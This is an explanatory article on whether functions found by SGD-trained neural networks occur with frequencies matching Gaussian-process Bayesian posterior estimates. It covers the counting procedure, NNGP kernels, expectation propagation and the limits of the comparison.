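# Comparing SGD-trained neural networks with Gaussian-process posterior samples

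## What is being compared, and why does it matter?

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training is a search for weights that make the network give the right answers on a set of labelled examples. The search usually starts from random weights and proceeds by stochastic gradient descent (SGD). At each step, the training program takes a small batch of examples, calculates how a slight change in each weight would alter the error on that batch, and shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the error. Because the starting weights and the order of the batches are both random, two runs on the same examples end with different weights, and the resulting networks often disagree about some inputs outside those examples.

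When a network is trained with SGD many thousands of times, some of the resulting functions turn up far more often than others. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2020) compares those frequencies with the Bayesian posterior, which is the probability that an untrained network with random weights computes each function, given that it classifies every training example correctly. The paper estimates the posterior with a Gaussian process, the statistical model that a random network approaches as its layers grow very wide, and finds that the two sets of numbers broadly match. The match interested the researchers because it bears on an older problem, why large networks work on new data at all.

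### The overparameterisation puzzle

Neural networks in practical use tend to be overparameterised, meaning they have far more weights than training examples. Experience with curve fitting suggests that such models should generalise poorly. Chris Mingard, the study's first author, illustrates this in the blog post *Neural networks are fundamentally (almost) Bayesian* by fitting polynomials to five points from a slightly distorted sine wave. A polynomial of degree 5 came fairly close to the wave. One of degree 50, which has 51 coefficients and can therefore pass through five points in infinitely many ways, did not. A neural network with more than 10,000 weights might be expected to do worse still, but it produced a simple curve that was not quite a sine but was better than the degree-50 polynomial. When Mingard added points that lay off this curve, the network fitted those too, which shows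 that it could have fitted the original five points with many other curves.

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, after replacing the training labels with random ones that had no relation to the images. A version of the Inception network with about 1.65 million weights fitted the random labels perfectly but scored 9.78% on test images, about what guessing gives. Trained on the true labels, the same network also reached 100% on the training images, and it scored 85.75% on the test images. That run used neither random cropping of the images nor a penalty on large weights, the two standard precautions against overfitting that the paper tried on this network. Using both raised the test score to 89.05%, a useful gain, but they don't explain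 the gap between 85.75% and 9.78%.

SGD fitted the random labels with only a modest increase in training time, so it cannot be limited to a small, inflexible subset of the functions that the network could compute, as Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) point out in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*. This matters because classical statistical learning theory guarantees that training error is a good guide to error on new examples only when the set of functions is inflexible enough. The theory doesn't imply that learning with a flexible set will fail, but it gives no reason to expect the 85.75% either.

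Let S be the training set, which every network in an experiment must classify without error, and E the test set, the held-out inputs used to compare the networks (50 or 100 of them in these experiments). Suppose E is 100 images of handwritten digits and the task is to say whether each digit is odd or even. There are 2^100 ways to label E, about 1.3 × 10^30, and an overparameterised network that fits S could in principle produce any of them. More than half of these labellings get between 47 and 53 images wrong. Only about 167,000, roughly one in 10^25, get three or fewer wrong. Yet when Mingard and colleagues trained a network on 10,000 digits, its average error on E was 1.88%.

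### Two explanations

Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner arrive at some functions rather than others that fit the data equally well. Neural networks must have a strong inductive bias, but researchers disagree about where it comes from.

Many sets of weights fit the training set S, and on one account the path SGD takes leads to ones that generalise well. Zhang and colleagues leaned towards this view. They showed that for linear models SGD settles on a solution with small weights, and so acts as an implicit regulariser, and they suggested looking for the properties networks inherit from being trained with SGD. A large literature followed, much of it about flat minima, which are regions of weight space where the error hardly changes if the weights move a little. Researchers hoped that the noise in SGD pushes training towards these regions and that solutions there generalise better.

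The other account is that the bias exists in the network before training starts. Different weight settings that fit S can produce different functions. If functions that generalise well take up nearly all the volume of weight settings that fit S, then almost any method of finding a fit will end on one of them, and SGD doesn't need to favour them. SGD's contribution is to find a fit in a feasible amount of time, which drawing random weights until a network happened to fit 10,000 images would not do.

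Some evidence already pointed towards this volume account. In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) noted that networks generalise well under quite different optimisers, some of which use no gradients. They also noted that in earlier experiments plain gradient descent, which lacks SGD's random batches, came within a few percentage points of SGD. This evidence is indirect, because all the methods might share some preference that random sampling lacks.

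Mingard and colleagues separate the question of why an overparameterised network generalises at all from the question of how to gain a few more points of accuracy in a network that already generalises. Batch size, learning rate and choice of optimiser certainly matter for the second question. The dispute between the optimiser and volume accounts is about the first, where the gap to explain is between 86% and 10% accuracy.

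### From weights to functions

Testing the volume account requires a measure of how much of weight space corresponds to each function. Valle Pérez and colleagues made this possible by introducing the parameter-function map, which takes a setting of the weights, θ, and returns the function the network computes with them, f_θ. When the output is yes or no, a small change in θ often leaves every answer unchanged, so many settings give the same function.

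Now draw the weights at random from some fixed distribution P_par(θ), typically a bell curve for each weight. The probability that the network computes f is the prior:

P(f) = ∫ 1[M(θ) = f] P_par(θ) dθ

Here M is the parameter-function map, and the bracket equals 1 if the weights θ give f and 0 otherwise. P(f) is thus the share of weight space that gives f, weighted by how likely a random draw is to produce those weights.

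These shares can differ by many orders of magnitude, though nothing guarantees it. Valle Pérez and colleagues measured them for a small network with seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units and one binary output. Seven binary inputs can be set in 128 ways, so there are 2^128 possible functions. The researchers drew up to 10^10 random settings of the weights and counted how often each function appeared. The frequencies spanned as many orders of magnitude as the sample could resolve, and a curve that fitted the counts with no adjustable parameters implied a range of about 39 orders of magnitude over all functions. The common functions were simple, meaning that a compression algorithm could describe their output tables briefly. Changing the distribution of the random weights made very little difference. The effect also appears on real images. In *Deep Neural Networks are biased, at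 initialisation, towards simple functions*, Mingard reports drawing 10^7 random networks and recording how each one labelled 100 handwritten digits. Some labellings had a probability as high as 0.05, whereas fair coin flips would give each labelling a probability of about 10^-30.

The inference that simple functions will generalise depends on what real-world tasks are like. Sterkenburg and colleagues object to explanations that make this inference. The classical theorems concern the simplicity of a whole class of functions, and Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem that links the simplicity of an individual function to its performance on new data. Valle Pérez and colleagues justify the inference by their belief that real-world tasks have simple structure, and their own small network generalised badly when they gave it a complex target. The experiments on trained networks can partly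 avoid relying on this inference because they count each function's mistakes on E directly.

### The posterior, with a small example

What matters for a trained network is the share of weight space that a function occupies among those that fit S. Bayes' rule supplies it. The likelihood P(S|f) is the probability of seeing the training labels if f is the true function, and with noise-free labels it can take only two values: 1 if f gets every example in S right, and 0 if it gets any wrong. Then

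P_B(f|S) = P(S|f) P(f) / P(S)

which, for a function that fits S, is simply P(f)/P(S). The denominator P(S), the marginal likelihood, is the sum of the priors of all functions that fit S, or in other words the chance that a random network classifies S perfectly. In these experiments a function means a labelling of S and E together. Since every function in play labels S correctly, what tells two of them apart is how they label E.

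Suppose that only four functions fit S, and that their priors are as follows.

| Function | Prior P(f) | Posterior P(f)/P(S) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.04 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.009 | 0.18 |
| C | 0.0009 | 0.018 |
| D | 0.0001 | 0.002 |

The prior probabilities of the functions that fit S add up to P(S) = 0.05. Nineteen in twenty random networks get at least one point in S wrong, and the zero likelihood excludes them. Dividing by 0.05 makes the remaining probabilities add up to 1 without changing their ratios, so A is still about 4.4 times as probable as B. Any prior bias towards some of these functions therefore carries over to the posterior.

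### What training does, and what the comparison can tell

The remaining quantity is P_OPT(f|S), the probability that an optimiser ends at f (P_SGD when the optimiser is plain SGD). Draw initial weights θ_i at random, train on S, and look at which function the final weights θ_f compute:

P_OPT(f|S) = ∫∫ 1[M(θ_f) = f] P_OPT(θ_f|θ_i, S) P_par(θ_i) dθ_i dθ_f

The middle factor is the probability that training carries θ_i to θ_f. Mingard and colleagues normally stop training after the first pass through S that leaves the network making no mistakes on it. P_B measures how much of parameter space produces a function, while P_OPT measures how much of the space of starting points leads to that function through training. The two need not agree. A function that occupies a small region of parameter space would have a low P_B but a high P_OPT if training reached that region from a wide range of starting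 points.

If the network in the toy example is trained 1,000 times and finds A about 800 times, B about 180 times, C about 18 times and D twice, then SGD adds nothing to the choice among functions that fit the data. If the counts are instead 300, 650, 40 and 10, random sampling cannot explain them, and the extra weight on B must come from the optimiser. In Mingard and colleagues' framing, a significant difference between P_OPT and P_B would make SGD an important source of inductive bias, while broad similarity across many architectures, datasets and optimisers would mean that the prior is the main source.

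Agreement alone does not explain good generalisation. If function A mislabelled half of E, the tally of 800 would still match the posterior, but the network would usually be useless. For the volume account to hold, training must track the posterior, and the posterior must put most of its probability on functions with few errors. Disagreement would not necessarily show that SGD helps generalisation either, because the optimiser might be moving probability towards worse functions.

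### How the study came about

The question arose from a gap in the 2018 work. Valle Pérez and colleagues wanted a guarantee on test error, and they used a PAC-Bayes theorem, a type of result that bounds the average error of a classifier drawn at random from a distribution. For a classifier drawn from the posterior above, with m training examples, the bound on the average error ε takes the form

−ln(1 − ε) ≤ [ln(1/P(S)) + ln(2m/δ)] / (m − 1)

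and holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of training set. The more readily random networks produce the training labels, the lower the ceiling on error. With 10,000 training images the ceiling for a convolutional network was 13.4% on handwritten digits, where the measured error was 2.3%, and 48.5% on CIFAR-10 with its classes merged into two, where the measured error was 32.0%. These are loose bounds. Guessing between two classes gives an error of 50%, so the ceiling for the digits is well below the trivial level and the one for CIFAR-10 only just below it, though the two do rank the tasks correctly.

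The theorem, though, is about classifiers drawn from the posterior, while the measured errors came from networks trained by an optimiser. To connect the two, the three researchers made what they called an informal assumption that stochastic gradient descent "samples the zero-error region close to uniformly". They tested it on the seven-input network, using Adam (a popular variant of SGD) and a modified SGD, because plain SGD did not reach zero error on that task. The probabilities with which these optimisers found individual functions agreed closely with the Gaussian-process estimates, with some scatter whose source the researchers could not easily identify. They called the evidence promising but said the question "needs much further work".

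The 2020 study carried out that further work on larger networks, using images, film reviews and radar data. Mingard and colleagues published it in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in February 2021. Researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as their developers intend, took notice because the study bears on which behaviour training will select from the many that fit the training data. Joar Skalse, another of the four authors, presented the work to them in the post *Why Neural Networks Generalise, and Why They Are (Kind of) Bayesian*.

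## How is the frequency of a function measured in trained networks?

The integral that defines P_OPT(f|S) is impractical to calculate for a network with nearly two million weights, the size of the main network in these experiments. So Mingard and colleagues estimate P_OPT(f|S) as the fraction of many training runs that end at f. This requires a rule for deciding when two trained networks compute the same function.

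### A function as a string of labels

Requiring two networks to give the same answer to every possible input before treating them as the same function would make counting useless. A handwritten digit in these experiments has 28 × 28 pixels with 256 possible shades each, which makes about 10^1888 possible images, nearly all of them noise. Two networks with different weights will almost certainly disagree about some of these, so every run would produce a new function and every count would be 1.

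Mingard and colleagues therefore compare networks only on E. They write each function as a string of 0s and 1s whose nth character is the label the network gives to the nth input in E. They leave out the labels on S because these are the same for every network that fits S. If E has 100 inputs, there are 2^100 possible strings.

Suppose E has only five images, with true labels 1, 0, 1, 1 and 0. The network outputs one number for each image. A positive output counts as the label 1, and a zero or negative output counts as 0.

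| Run | Outputs on the five images | Recorded function | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3, −1.1, 0.4, 3.0, −0.2 | 10110 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.9, −2.5, −0.1, 1.7, −1.4 | 10010 | 1 |
| 3 | 4.1, −0.3, 1.8, 0.6, −2.2 | 10110 | 0 |

Runs 1 and 3 end at the same function, although their outputs differ, so the tally is two for 10110 and one for 10010. The size of an output, which one might read as the network's confidence, does not affect the tally. Neither do the true labels of E, which the researchers use afterwards to count each function's errors.

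Mingard's blog post *Neural networks are fundamentally (almost) Bayesian* describes this as coarse-graining. Each string stands for a huge group of functions that agree on E but may disagree elsewhere. The measured frequency is the frequency of the whole group, so it depends on which images are in E. When Mingard and colleagues replaced their usual 100 digits with a different 100, the string with no errors became noticeably more probable.

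One experiment by Mingard and colleagues needs no coarse-graining because its network, taken from Valle Pérez and colleagues, reads seven bits and so has only 128 possible inputs. They train it on 32 of them and record its answers on all 128, so the string of answers is the complete function. Even then, there are 2^96 ways to label the remaining 96 inputs, about 8 × 10^28. They also wanted to sample random weights directly for comparison. Random weights would hardly ever fit the training labels of a rare target function, so they chose targets that random networks of this kind produce fairly often.

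### The counting procedure

Before each experiment, the researchers fix the architecture, S, E, the optimiser and the loss, which is the measure of error that training tries to reduce. The loss is either mean-square error (MSE) or cross-entropy (CE). Each run then has four steps.

1. Draw the initial weights at random from a bell curve with its extremes cut off. In a fully connected layer of width w the standard deviation is 1/√w, so for a layer of 1,024 units it is 1/32.
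2. Train on S until the end of the first epoch (one complete pass through S) with no training errors. With 10,000 images in batches of 32, an epoch consists of 313 updates to the weights.
3. If the network has not managed this within a set maximum number of iterations, discard the run.
4. Otherwise, feed in the inputs of E, convert each output to 0 or 1, and record the string.

After n successful runs, of which ρ_f ended at the function f, the estimate is

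P_OPT(f|S) ≈ ρ_f / n

The threshold of 0 in the last step suits both losses. For MSE, the training targets are −1 and 1, so 0 is the midpoint. For CE, the loss converts the output into a probability that the label is 1, and an output of 0 gives a probability of one half.

Step 2 depends on whether the network classifies the examples correctly, not on the size of the loss. If the target is 1 and the output is 0.1, the classification is correct even though the squared error is still 0.81. A run can therefore stop when the network is only just inside the region of weight space that fits S. To test whether the frequencies depend on stopping so early, Mingard and colleagues also overtrained networks, continuing for a set number of epochs (64 in several cases) after reaching zero training error.

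Discarding runs in step 3 makes the frequencies add up to 1 over the functions that fit S, as the posterior probabilities do. The estimate therefore describes only successful runs and does not reflect how often training gets stuck.

Mingard and colleagues did between 10^4 and 10^6 training runs for most systems, and they give 10^7 as the upper end of the range. Computing time largely determined the number of runs. Networks usually took considerably longer to reach zero training error with MSE than with CE, so many of the experiments use CE, even though the posterior is harder to calculate with it. The most computationally demanding network, which classified film reviews, was trained 10^4 times with CE and only 2,200 times with MSE.

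### How small a probability can counting reach?

If f is rare and appears in k runs, the standard error of the count is about √k, so the relative error of the estimated probability is about 1/√k. For a million runs, this gives the following.

| Times found in 10^6 runs | Estimated probability | Relative error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^−6 | 100% |
| 10 | 10^−5 | 32% |
| 100 | 10^−4 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 10^−2 | 1% |

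Mingard and colleagues normally plot a function at its measured frequency only if they found it at least ten times. They place rarer functions on the axes of the graph but still include them in the average error. With 10^6 runs, the lowest frequency plotted as measured is therefore 10^−5, and since no probability exceeds 1, the graph can show at most five orders of magnitude. It can show at most four with 10^5 runs, and a little over two with the 2,200 runs on film reviews.

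That is a small part of the whole range. The average probability of the 2^100 strings is about 10^−30, and a million runs can find at most a million of them. Counting works because some strings are much more likely than others. If all were equally likely, the chance of seeing any string twice in a million runs would be about 4 × 10^−19. A function that appears ten times is far more probable than average, so this kind of experiment compares training with the posterior only on functions that are much more likely than average under at least one of them.

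Frequency estimates for rare functions are noisy. If a function has a probability of 10^−5 under both training and the posterior, and the researchers take 10^6 samples of each, the two estimates will typically differ by a factor of about 1.6 through chance. A gap of that size is not evidence of a real difference, but a tenfold gap would be.

The cut-off also distorts which functions get plotted. A function with an expected count of 7 has about a 17% chance of reaching 10, and when it does, the graph overstates its frequency. A function with an expected count of 10 has about a 46% chance of falling short and ending up on an axis.

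### The cost of a larger test set

More images in E would tell the networks apart more finely, but the number of runs needed rises very steeply. The reason is that a trained network's mistakes on different images are close to independent. Mingard and colleagues estimated the probability p_i of mislabelling each image i, and then predicted the probability of a whole string by multiplying:

P(f|S) ≈ (product of p_i over the images f gets wrong) × (product of 1 − p_i over the images f gets right)

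The predictions were close to the counted frequencies for functions that appeared often enough to check, both for SGD and for posterior samples.

If a string has probability 10^−5 on 100 images, and the network's labels on another 100 images also have probability 10^−5, the combined string has probability 10^−10. Finding it ten times would take about 10^11 runs, compared with 10^6 for the original string. At one second per run, that is more than 3,000 years instead of about twelve days. Mingard and colleagues give the rule of thumb that doubling E roughly squares the number of samples needed for similar results. If they doubled E and kept to 10^6 runs, they could still measure the most common strings, but a string made of two equally probable halves would need a probability of at least 0.3% on each half.

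The same multiplication explains why the tasks had to be easy. Suppose a network has the same chance of error on every image. With a 2% error rate, it labels all 100 images correctly in about 13% of runs, which is easy to count. With 1,000 images, this falls to about 2 × 10^−9. Valle Pérez and colleagues' network had a 32% error rate on two-class CIFAR-10. At that rate, the most probable string of 100 labels would have a probability of about 2 × 10^−17, and a million runs would probably yield a million different strings. Real images vary in difficulty, and a few of them attract most of the mistakes, so the same mistakes recur and the common strings are more frequent than this calculation suggests. But the problem remains for any task with a high error rate.

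To make some functions frequent enough to find repeatedly on the film reviews, Mingard and colleagues cut E to 50 reviews, enlarged S to 45,000, and removed the most common words from the text. A larger S generally helps. On handwritten digits, the same number of runs produced fewer distinct functions as S grew, with higher probabilities on average.

Reducing every task to two classes also makes runs more likely to share a string. With ten classes there would be 10^100 possible strings, and a network could mislabel each image in nine ways, so runs that now share a string would often produce different ones. Some mistakes disappear when the task is only to label digits odd or even, since a network that confuses a 3 with a 5 still gives the right answer.

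These choices limit the evidence to tasks on which the network does well. Mingard and colleagues acknowledge this, and suggest that the optimiser's own bias may be larger in systems with higher error. If so, counting works worst on the tasks where SGD's bias is most likely to matter.

### Functions missing from one sample

When both the trained networks and the posterior are sampled, some functions appear in only one of the two samples. The graphs place such a function on an axis, at the minimum value for the method that did not produce it, so that the point is visible. This position is a plotting convention, not an estimate of the function's probability under that method.

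A function with a true probability of 10^−6 has a 37% chance of never appearing in a million runs. If a function never appears in n runs, one can say with 95% confidence only that its probability is below about 3/n. For 10^6 runs that is 3 × 10^−6, which is still 10^24 times the average probability of a string. In most of the graphs, a point on an axis doesn't necessarily mean the function was absent, because the researchers also put functions there that they had found up to nine times.

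The problem is worse when the two samples differ in size. On the film reviews with MSE, Mingard and colleagues drew 26,000 samples from the posterior but trained only 2,200 networks. If a function appeared ten times among the posterior samples and training produces it with the same probability, it should appear less than once, on average, among the trained networks, and there is a 43% chance that it would not appear at all. Many functions would therefore appear in only one of the two samples even if training reproduced the posterior exactly.

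A function's absence from one sample is good evidence that its probabilities under training and under the posterior differ when the other sample implies that it should have appeared many times. Suppose a function's frequency in the posterior sample is 10^−4. If training found it with the same probability, a million runs would find it about 100 times on average, and the chance of never finding it would be about 4 × 10^−44.

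## How is the posterior probability of the same function computed?

The simplest way to measure P_B(f|S) is to draw networks with random weights, keep those that classify S correctly without training them, and count how often each labelling of E appears. Mingard and colleagues can do this for the seven-bit network, which has 32 training examples, but not for 10,000 images.

For a fully connected network, in which every unit takes input from every unit in the layer before, Valle Pérez and colleagues used the 2018 error bound to calculate a ceiling of 16.9% on the error after training on 10,000 handwritten digits. Putting that ceiling back into the bound's formula implies that P(S), the chance that a random network labels all 10,000 digits correctly, is roughly 10^−800. Coin flips would succeed with probability 10^−3010, so random networks are strongly biased towards the right labels. But P(S)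 is still far too small to estimate by random sampling, because sampling a trillion networks a second for the whole age of the universe would give only about 4 × 10^29 draws.

Mingard and colleagues therefore replace the random network with a Gaussian process, whose posterior they can compute exactly in one case and approximately in the other.

### Why a wide random network behaves like a Gaussian process

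A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. The values of the random function at any finite set of inputs follow a joint Gaussian distribution, the many-dimensional version of the bell curve. The mean at each input and the covariance between the values at each pair of inputs determine this distribution. The kernel, K(x, x′), gives the covariance. If K(x, x′) is large relative to K(x, x) and K(x′, x′), the random function tends to take similar values at x and x′.

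Random networks enter through the central limit theorem, which says that a sum of many independent random numbers approximately follows a bell curve, even if the individual numbers don't. The output of a network with one hidden layer of N units is

z(x) = b + Σ_j W_j φ(h_j(x))

where h_j(x) is the input that hidden unit j receives, φ is the unit's response, W_j is the weight on its connection to the output, and b is a constant called the bias. If the weights are random and independent, the N terms of the sum are too. Let the variance of each W_j be σ_w²/N, so that the sum doesn't grow with N. As N increases, the output at any one input approaches a Gaussian, and the outputs at several inputs approach a joint Gaussian. They are correlated because the same weights produce all of them.

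Radford Neal proved this for one hidden layer in 1994. Lee, Bahri and colleagues extended it in *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes* (2017) to networks of any depth, by letting the layers become infinitely wide one after another. Once the first layer is infinitely wide, the inputs to the second layer's units are independent draws from a Gaussian process, so the same argument applies. They named the resulting process the neural network Gaussian process (NNGP). Similar results exist for convolutional networks and networks with attention layers, according to the review *Priors in Bayesian Deep Learning* (2021).

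### The kernel

The mean of the NNGP is zero because the weights and biases have mean zero, so the kernel determines everything else. It can be calculated layer by layer. For an input of d numbers, the covariance between the signals that a first-layer unit receives from x and x′ is

K⁰(x, x′) = σ_b² + σ_w² (x · x′)/d

where σ_b² is the variance of the biases and x · x′ is the sum of the products of corresponding pixels. For ReLU units, which pass on a positive signal unchanged and turn a negative one into 0, each later layer follows from the one before:

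K^l(x, x′) = σ_b² + (σ_w²/2π) √(K^(l−1)(x, x) K^(l−1)(x′, x′)) [sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ]

cos θ = K^(l−1)(x, x′) / √(K^(l−1)(x, x) K^(l−1)(x′, x′))

Here cos θ is the correlation between the two signals at the previous layer. The square root sets the scale, and the bracket converts the old correlation into a new covariance. When x and x′ are the same input, θ is 0 and the bracket equals π, so the rule multiplies the variance by σ_w²/2 and then adds σ_b². The main network in these experiments has two hidden layers, so it needs two applications of the rule.

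Two images with no bright pixels in common can have K⁰ equal to 0 for the pair and 1 for each image with itself. With σ_w² = 2 and no biases, the first hidden layer raises the covariance of the pair from 0 to 1/π, or 0.318, and the second raises it to 0.494, while the variances stay at 1. Two Gaussian outputs with correlation 0.494 have the same sign about 66% of the time, so a random network of this kind gives the two images the same label that often. This correlation is one source of the uneven prior. If the outputs were independent, all 2^100 labellings of E would be equally likely.

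Lee and colleagues also found that each additional layer flattens the kernel, making the outputs for different inputs more alike. Convolutional networks have a different kernel, so changing the architecture changes the prior.

The calculation makes two approximations. First, it treats the networks as infinitely wide, but those in the experiments have finite layers, mostly of 1,024 units. Mingard and colleagues chose layers that were wide relative to the input to keep the networks close to the infinite-width limit. Second, the Gaussian process has a slightly different starting distribution from the trained networks. Fully connected layers start training with every bias at zero, but the prior gives the biases a small spread, typically with a standard deviation one tenth of that of the weights. This adds a small constant to the kernel at every layer, which the researchers expected to have little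 effect.

Larger changes to the variances can matter. On the seven-input network, Valle Pérez and colleagues set both σ_w and σ_b to 10 for their main comparison with trained networks. When they used 1 instead, the correlation was significantly worse.

### Posterior samples for the MSE loss

To compare with networks trained on mean-square error, Mingard and colleagues treat classification as regression on the targets −1 and 1, so the posterior concerns the real-valued output f(x_i) on each training input. The likelihood is Gaussian:

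P(S|f) = ∏_i (1/√(2πσ²)) exp(−(f(x_i) − y_i)² / (2σ²))

with σ² = 0.002. (The formula printed in their paper lacks the minus sign in the exponent. Without it, functions that fit worse would have a higher likelihood.) A variance of 0.002 means a standard deviation of about 0.045, so the outputs on S have to be very close to −1 or 1. An output of 0 where the target is 1 multiplies the likelihood by e^−250, or about 10^−109, compared with a perfect output.

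Mingard and colleagues chose the small variance to imitate SGD reaching a low loss. This imitation is only approximate, because most runs stop when some outputs may still be far from their targets.

With a Gaussian prior and a Gaussian likelihood, the posterior is also Gaussian, and matrix algebra gives it exactly. Write K_SS for the table of kernel values between training inputs, K_ES for those between test and training inputs, K_SE for the same table turned on its side, and K_EE for those between test inputs. The outputs on E then have mean and covariance

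μ = K_ES (K_SS + σ²I)⁻¹ y

Σ = K_EE − K_ES (K_SS + σ²I)⁻¹ K_SE

where y is the list of training targets and I is the identity matrix. The mean is a weighted sum of the training targets, and the covariance is the prior covariance minus the part that the training points account for. The labels do not appear in Σ at all.

The most computationally demanding step is solving a system of equations with a 10,000 × 10,000 matrix, which has to be done only once. Each posterior sample is then a set of 100 correlated random numbers with mean μ and covariance Σ. The researchers threshold these numbers at 0 and count the resulting strings, exactly as they do with trained networks. Sampling takes little compute because it involves no training. The main comparison used 10^6 samples, and some others used 10^7.

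Mingard and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure is not fully Bayesian, because it treats the labels on S and E differently. The output must be close to a target value on S, while only its sign counts on E. They believed the difference to be small. As with trained networks, counting cannot measure very small probabilities, so a function with a posterior probability of 10^−30 will never appear in the sample.

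### Scoring one function at a time for the CE loss

For networks trained with cross-entropy, Mingard and colleagues use the 0–1 likelihood from the definition of the posterior. The Gaussian process gives a hidden real-valued function, and an input is labelled 1 wherever that function is positive. The likelihood is 1 if the resulting labels match all of S and 0 otherwise. The calculation does not use the cross-entropy formula, despite the name "CE". They argue that the 0–1 likelihood best describes an optimiser that stops as soon as it makes no errors on S.

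P(S) is now the probability that 10,000 correlated Gaussian outputs all have the right signs. For two outputs with correlation r, the probability that both are positive is simply 1/4 + arcsin(r)/(2π), but no comparable formula exists for 10,000. The researchers therefore estimate P(S) with expectation propagation (EP), a general method for approximating probability distributions.

The exact posterior is proportional to the Gaussian prior multiplied by one step function for each training point, equal to 1 where the output has the right sign and 0 where it doesn't. The steps are what make the integral intractable. EP replaces each step with a scaled Gaussian bump, because a product of Gaussians can be integrated exactly. It adjusts the bumps one at a time:

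1. Remove the bump for one training point, which leaves a Gaussian shaped by the prior and all the other bumps.
2. Multiply this Gaussian by the true step function for that point, and calculate the total probability, mean and variance of the result. This concerns a single output, so there is a formula.
3. Choose a new bump that reproduces those three numbers.
4. Move on to the next point, and keep cycling until the bumps stop changing.

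Integrating the prior times the final bumps gives the estimate of P(S). This product is also a Gaussian approximation to the posterior, and one can draw samples from it as in the MSE case.

*Gaussian Probabilities and Expectation Propagation* (2011) tested EP on this kind of problem, computing the probability that a many-dimensional Gaussian variable falls in a given region. EP was often highly accurate, but it is easy to construct cases where it does badly.

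Mingard and colleagues use EP mainly to avoid sampling. A function is a labelling of S and E together, so its prior P(f) is the probability that 10,100 outputs all have the right signs. That is the same kind of quantity as P(S), with 100 more points. They run EP on both and take the ratio:

P_B(f|S) ≈ P_EP(f) / P_EP(S)

They call this the ratio-of-likelihoods approximation. For functions with high probability, it gave nearly the same answers as sampling from EP's approximate posterior. It doesn't require finding the function first. The researchers can take the correct labelling of E, flip 40 labels at random, and calculate the posterior probability of the resulting function, even if that probability is so small that no feasible sample would contain the function. They did this with 10 or 20 random functions at each level of error to see how the posterior probability falls as error increases.

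Small errors in either term can change the ratio greatly. If P(S) is about 10^−800, a function with a posterior probability of 10^−5 has a prior of about 10^−805, and a 1% error in the logarithm of either number would shift the answer by eight orders of magnitude. The logarithms are not known to within 1%. On sets of 1,000 inputs, Valle Pérez and colleagues could say only that the log-probabilities from EP and from the Laplace approximation, a cruder method, differed by less than about 10%. The ratio can still be useful because its two terms share 10,000 points, so much of the error should cancel. Any error left in P(S) multiplies the estimate for every function by the same factor, so it does not affect their order.

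### One training point and one test point

A case with two inputs, one training point and one test point, can be worked through by hand. Suppose the kernel is 1 for each input with itself and 0.6 between them, and the training label is +1. The goal is to find the probability that the test point also gets +1.

In the MSE calculation, the posterior mean at the test point is 0.6/1.002 = 0.599 and the variance is 1 − 0.36/1.002 = 0.641, so the standard deviation is 0.800. The probability that the output is positive is about 0.773, the area under the standard normal curve to the right of −0.599/0.800.

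With the 0–1 likelihood, P(S) is 1/2 because the training output is positive half the time. For the function f that labels both points +1, P(f) is 1/4 + arcsin(0.6)/(2π) = 0.352. The posterior probability of f is P(f)/P(S), about 0.705.

The answers differ because the Gaussian likelihood fixes the training output near 1, while the 0–1 likelihood requires only that it be positive. Half of all positive outputs from this prior are below 0.67, and small training outputs are weaker evidence about the test point. Only the MSE answer depends on the scale of the outputs. If every kernel entry were four times as large, the correlation would still be 0.6 and the 0–1 answer would still be 0.705, but the MSE answer would fall to about 0.646, because a target of 1 would be fairly small for an output whose standard deviation is 2.

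EP estimates P(f) as about 0.351 instead of 0.352, so the ratio gives 0.702. Sampling from EP's approximate posterior gives 0.707. The error in P(f) is less than half a percent, but this example has only two points, and in the experiments EP has to approximate more than 10,000 step functions at once.

### How wrong is EP, and what does rescaling do?

Mingard and colleagues found that EP estimates relative probabilities reasonably well and absolute ones less well. For the fully connected network on digits, they drew a million samples from the exact MSE posterior and a million from EP's approximate posterior, and compared the frequencies. The frequencies correlated, but EP's were systematically lower, and the trend had a slope below 1 on logarithmic axes.

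Some of that gap could come from the different likelihoods rather than EP. The researchers attribute it mainly to EP because SGD produces similar frequencies with either loss, apart from scatter. That argument is weak on its own because it assumes that SGD's frequencies reflect the posterior, which the experiments are meant to test. Better evidence comes from the seven-input network, where they could sample random weights directly and found that EP greatly underestimated the probabilities of the more complex functions.

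Mingard and colleagues say that EP underestimates probabilities and cite the 2018 paper for this, but in that paper Valle Pérez and colleagues wrote that EP appeared to overestimate them. Mingard and colleagues tested the point more thoroughly, so their account is the better guide to these experiments.

The posterior probabilities of all 2^100 functions must add up to 1, which provides another check on the EP estimates. Mingard and colleagues multiplied the average EP probability at each error level by the number of functions at that level, and the sum for the digits was about 0.1. They considered this encouraging, given the enormous range of the individual values, and noted that their random selection may have missed a few functions with unusually high probability.

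To compensate for EP's low values, they multiplied its posterior probabilities by a constant, chosen so that the probabilities of the functions found by the optimiser added up to 1. The less probability EP had given to those functions, the larger the constant.

| System | Rescaling factor | Total before rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network, handwritten digits (MNIST) | 3.59 | 0.28 |
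| Fully connected network, radar data (ionosphere) | 97 | 0.010 |
| LSTM, film reviews | 1.15 × 10^5 | 0.0000087 |

Expectation propagation (EP) was numerically unstable with the 0–1 likelihood for the LSTM, a network that reads text one word at a time, so the researchers used a smoothed likelihood. Smoothing made little difference to the log-probabilities on the digits. For the digits, they calculated the factor from the experiment with the highest raw total and applied it to the other graphs for the same network.

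A factor of 3.59 is small on graphs that cover several orders of magnitude, but a factor of 115,000 is large. The researchers trained the LSTM 10,000 times with CE, so its measured frequencies span at most four orders of magnitude, from 10^−4 to 1. The rescaling moved every point by about five orders of magnitude.

On logarithmic axes, rescaling shifts all the points by the same distance. The order of the functions, the slope of the trend and the scatter don't change, so they are still evidence. But rescaling removes most of the information about whether the probabilities agree in absolute size, because it is part of the reason that points on the rescaled graph lie near the line of equality.

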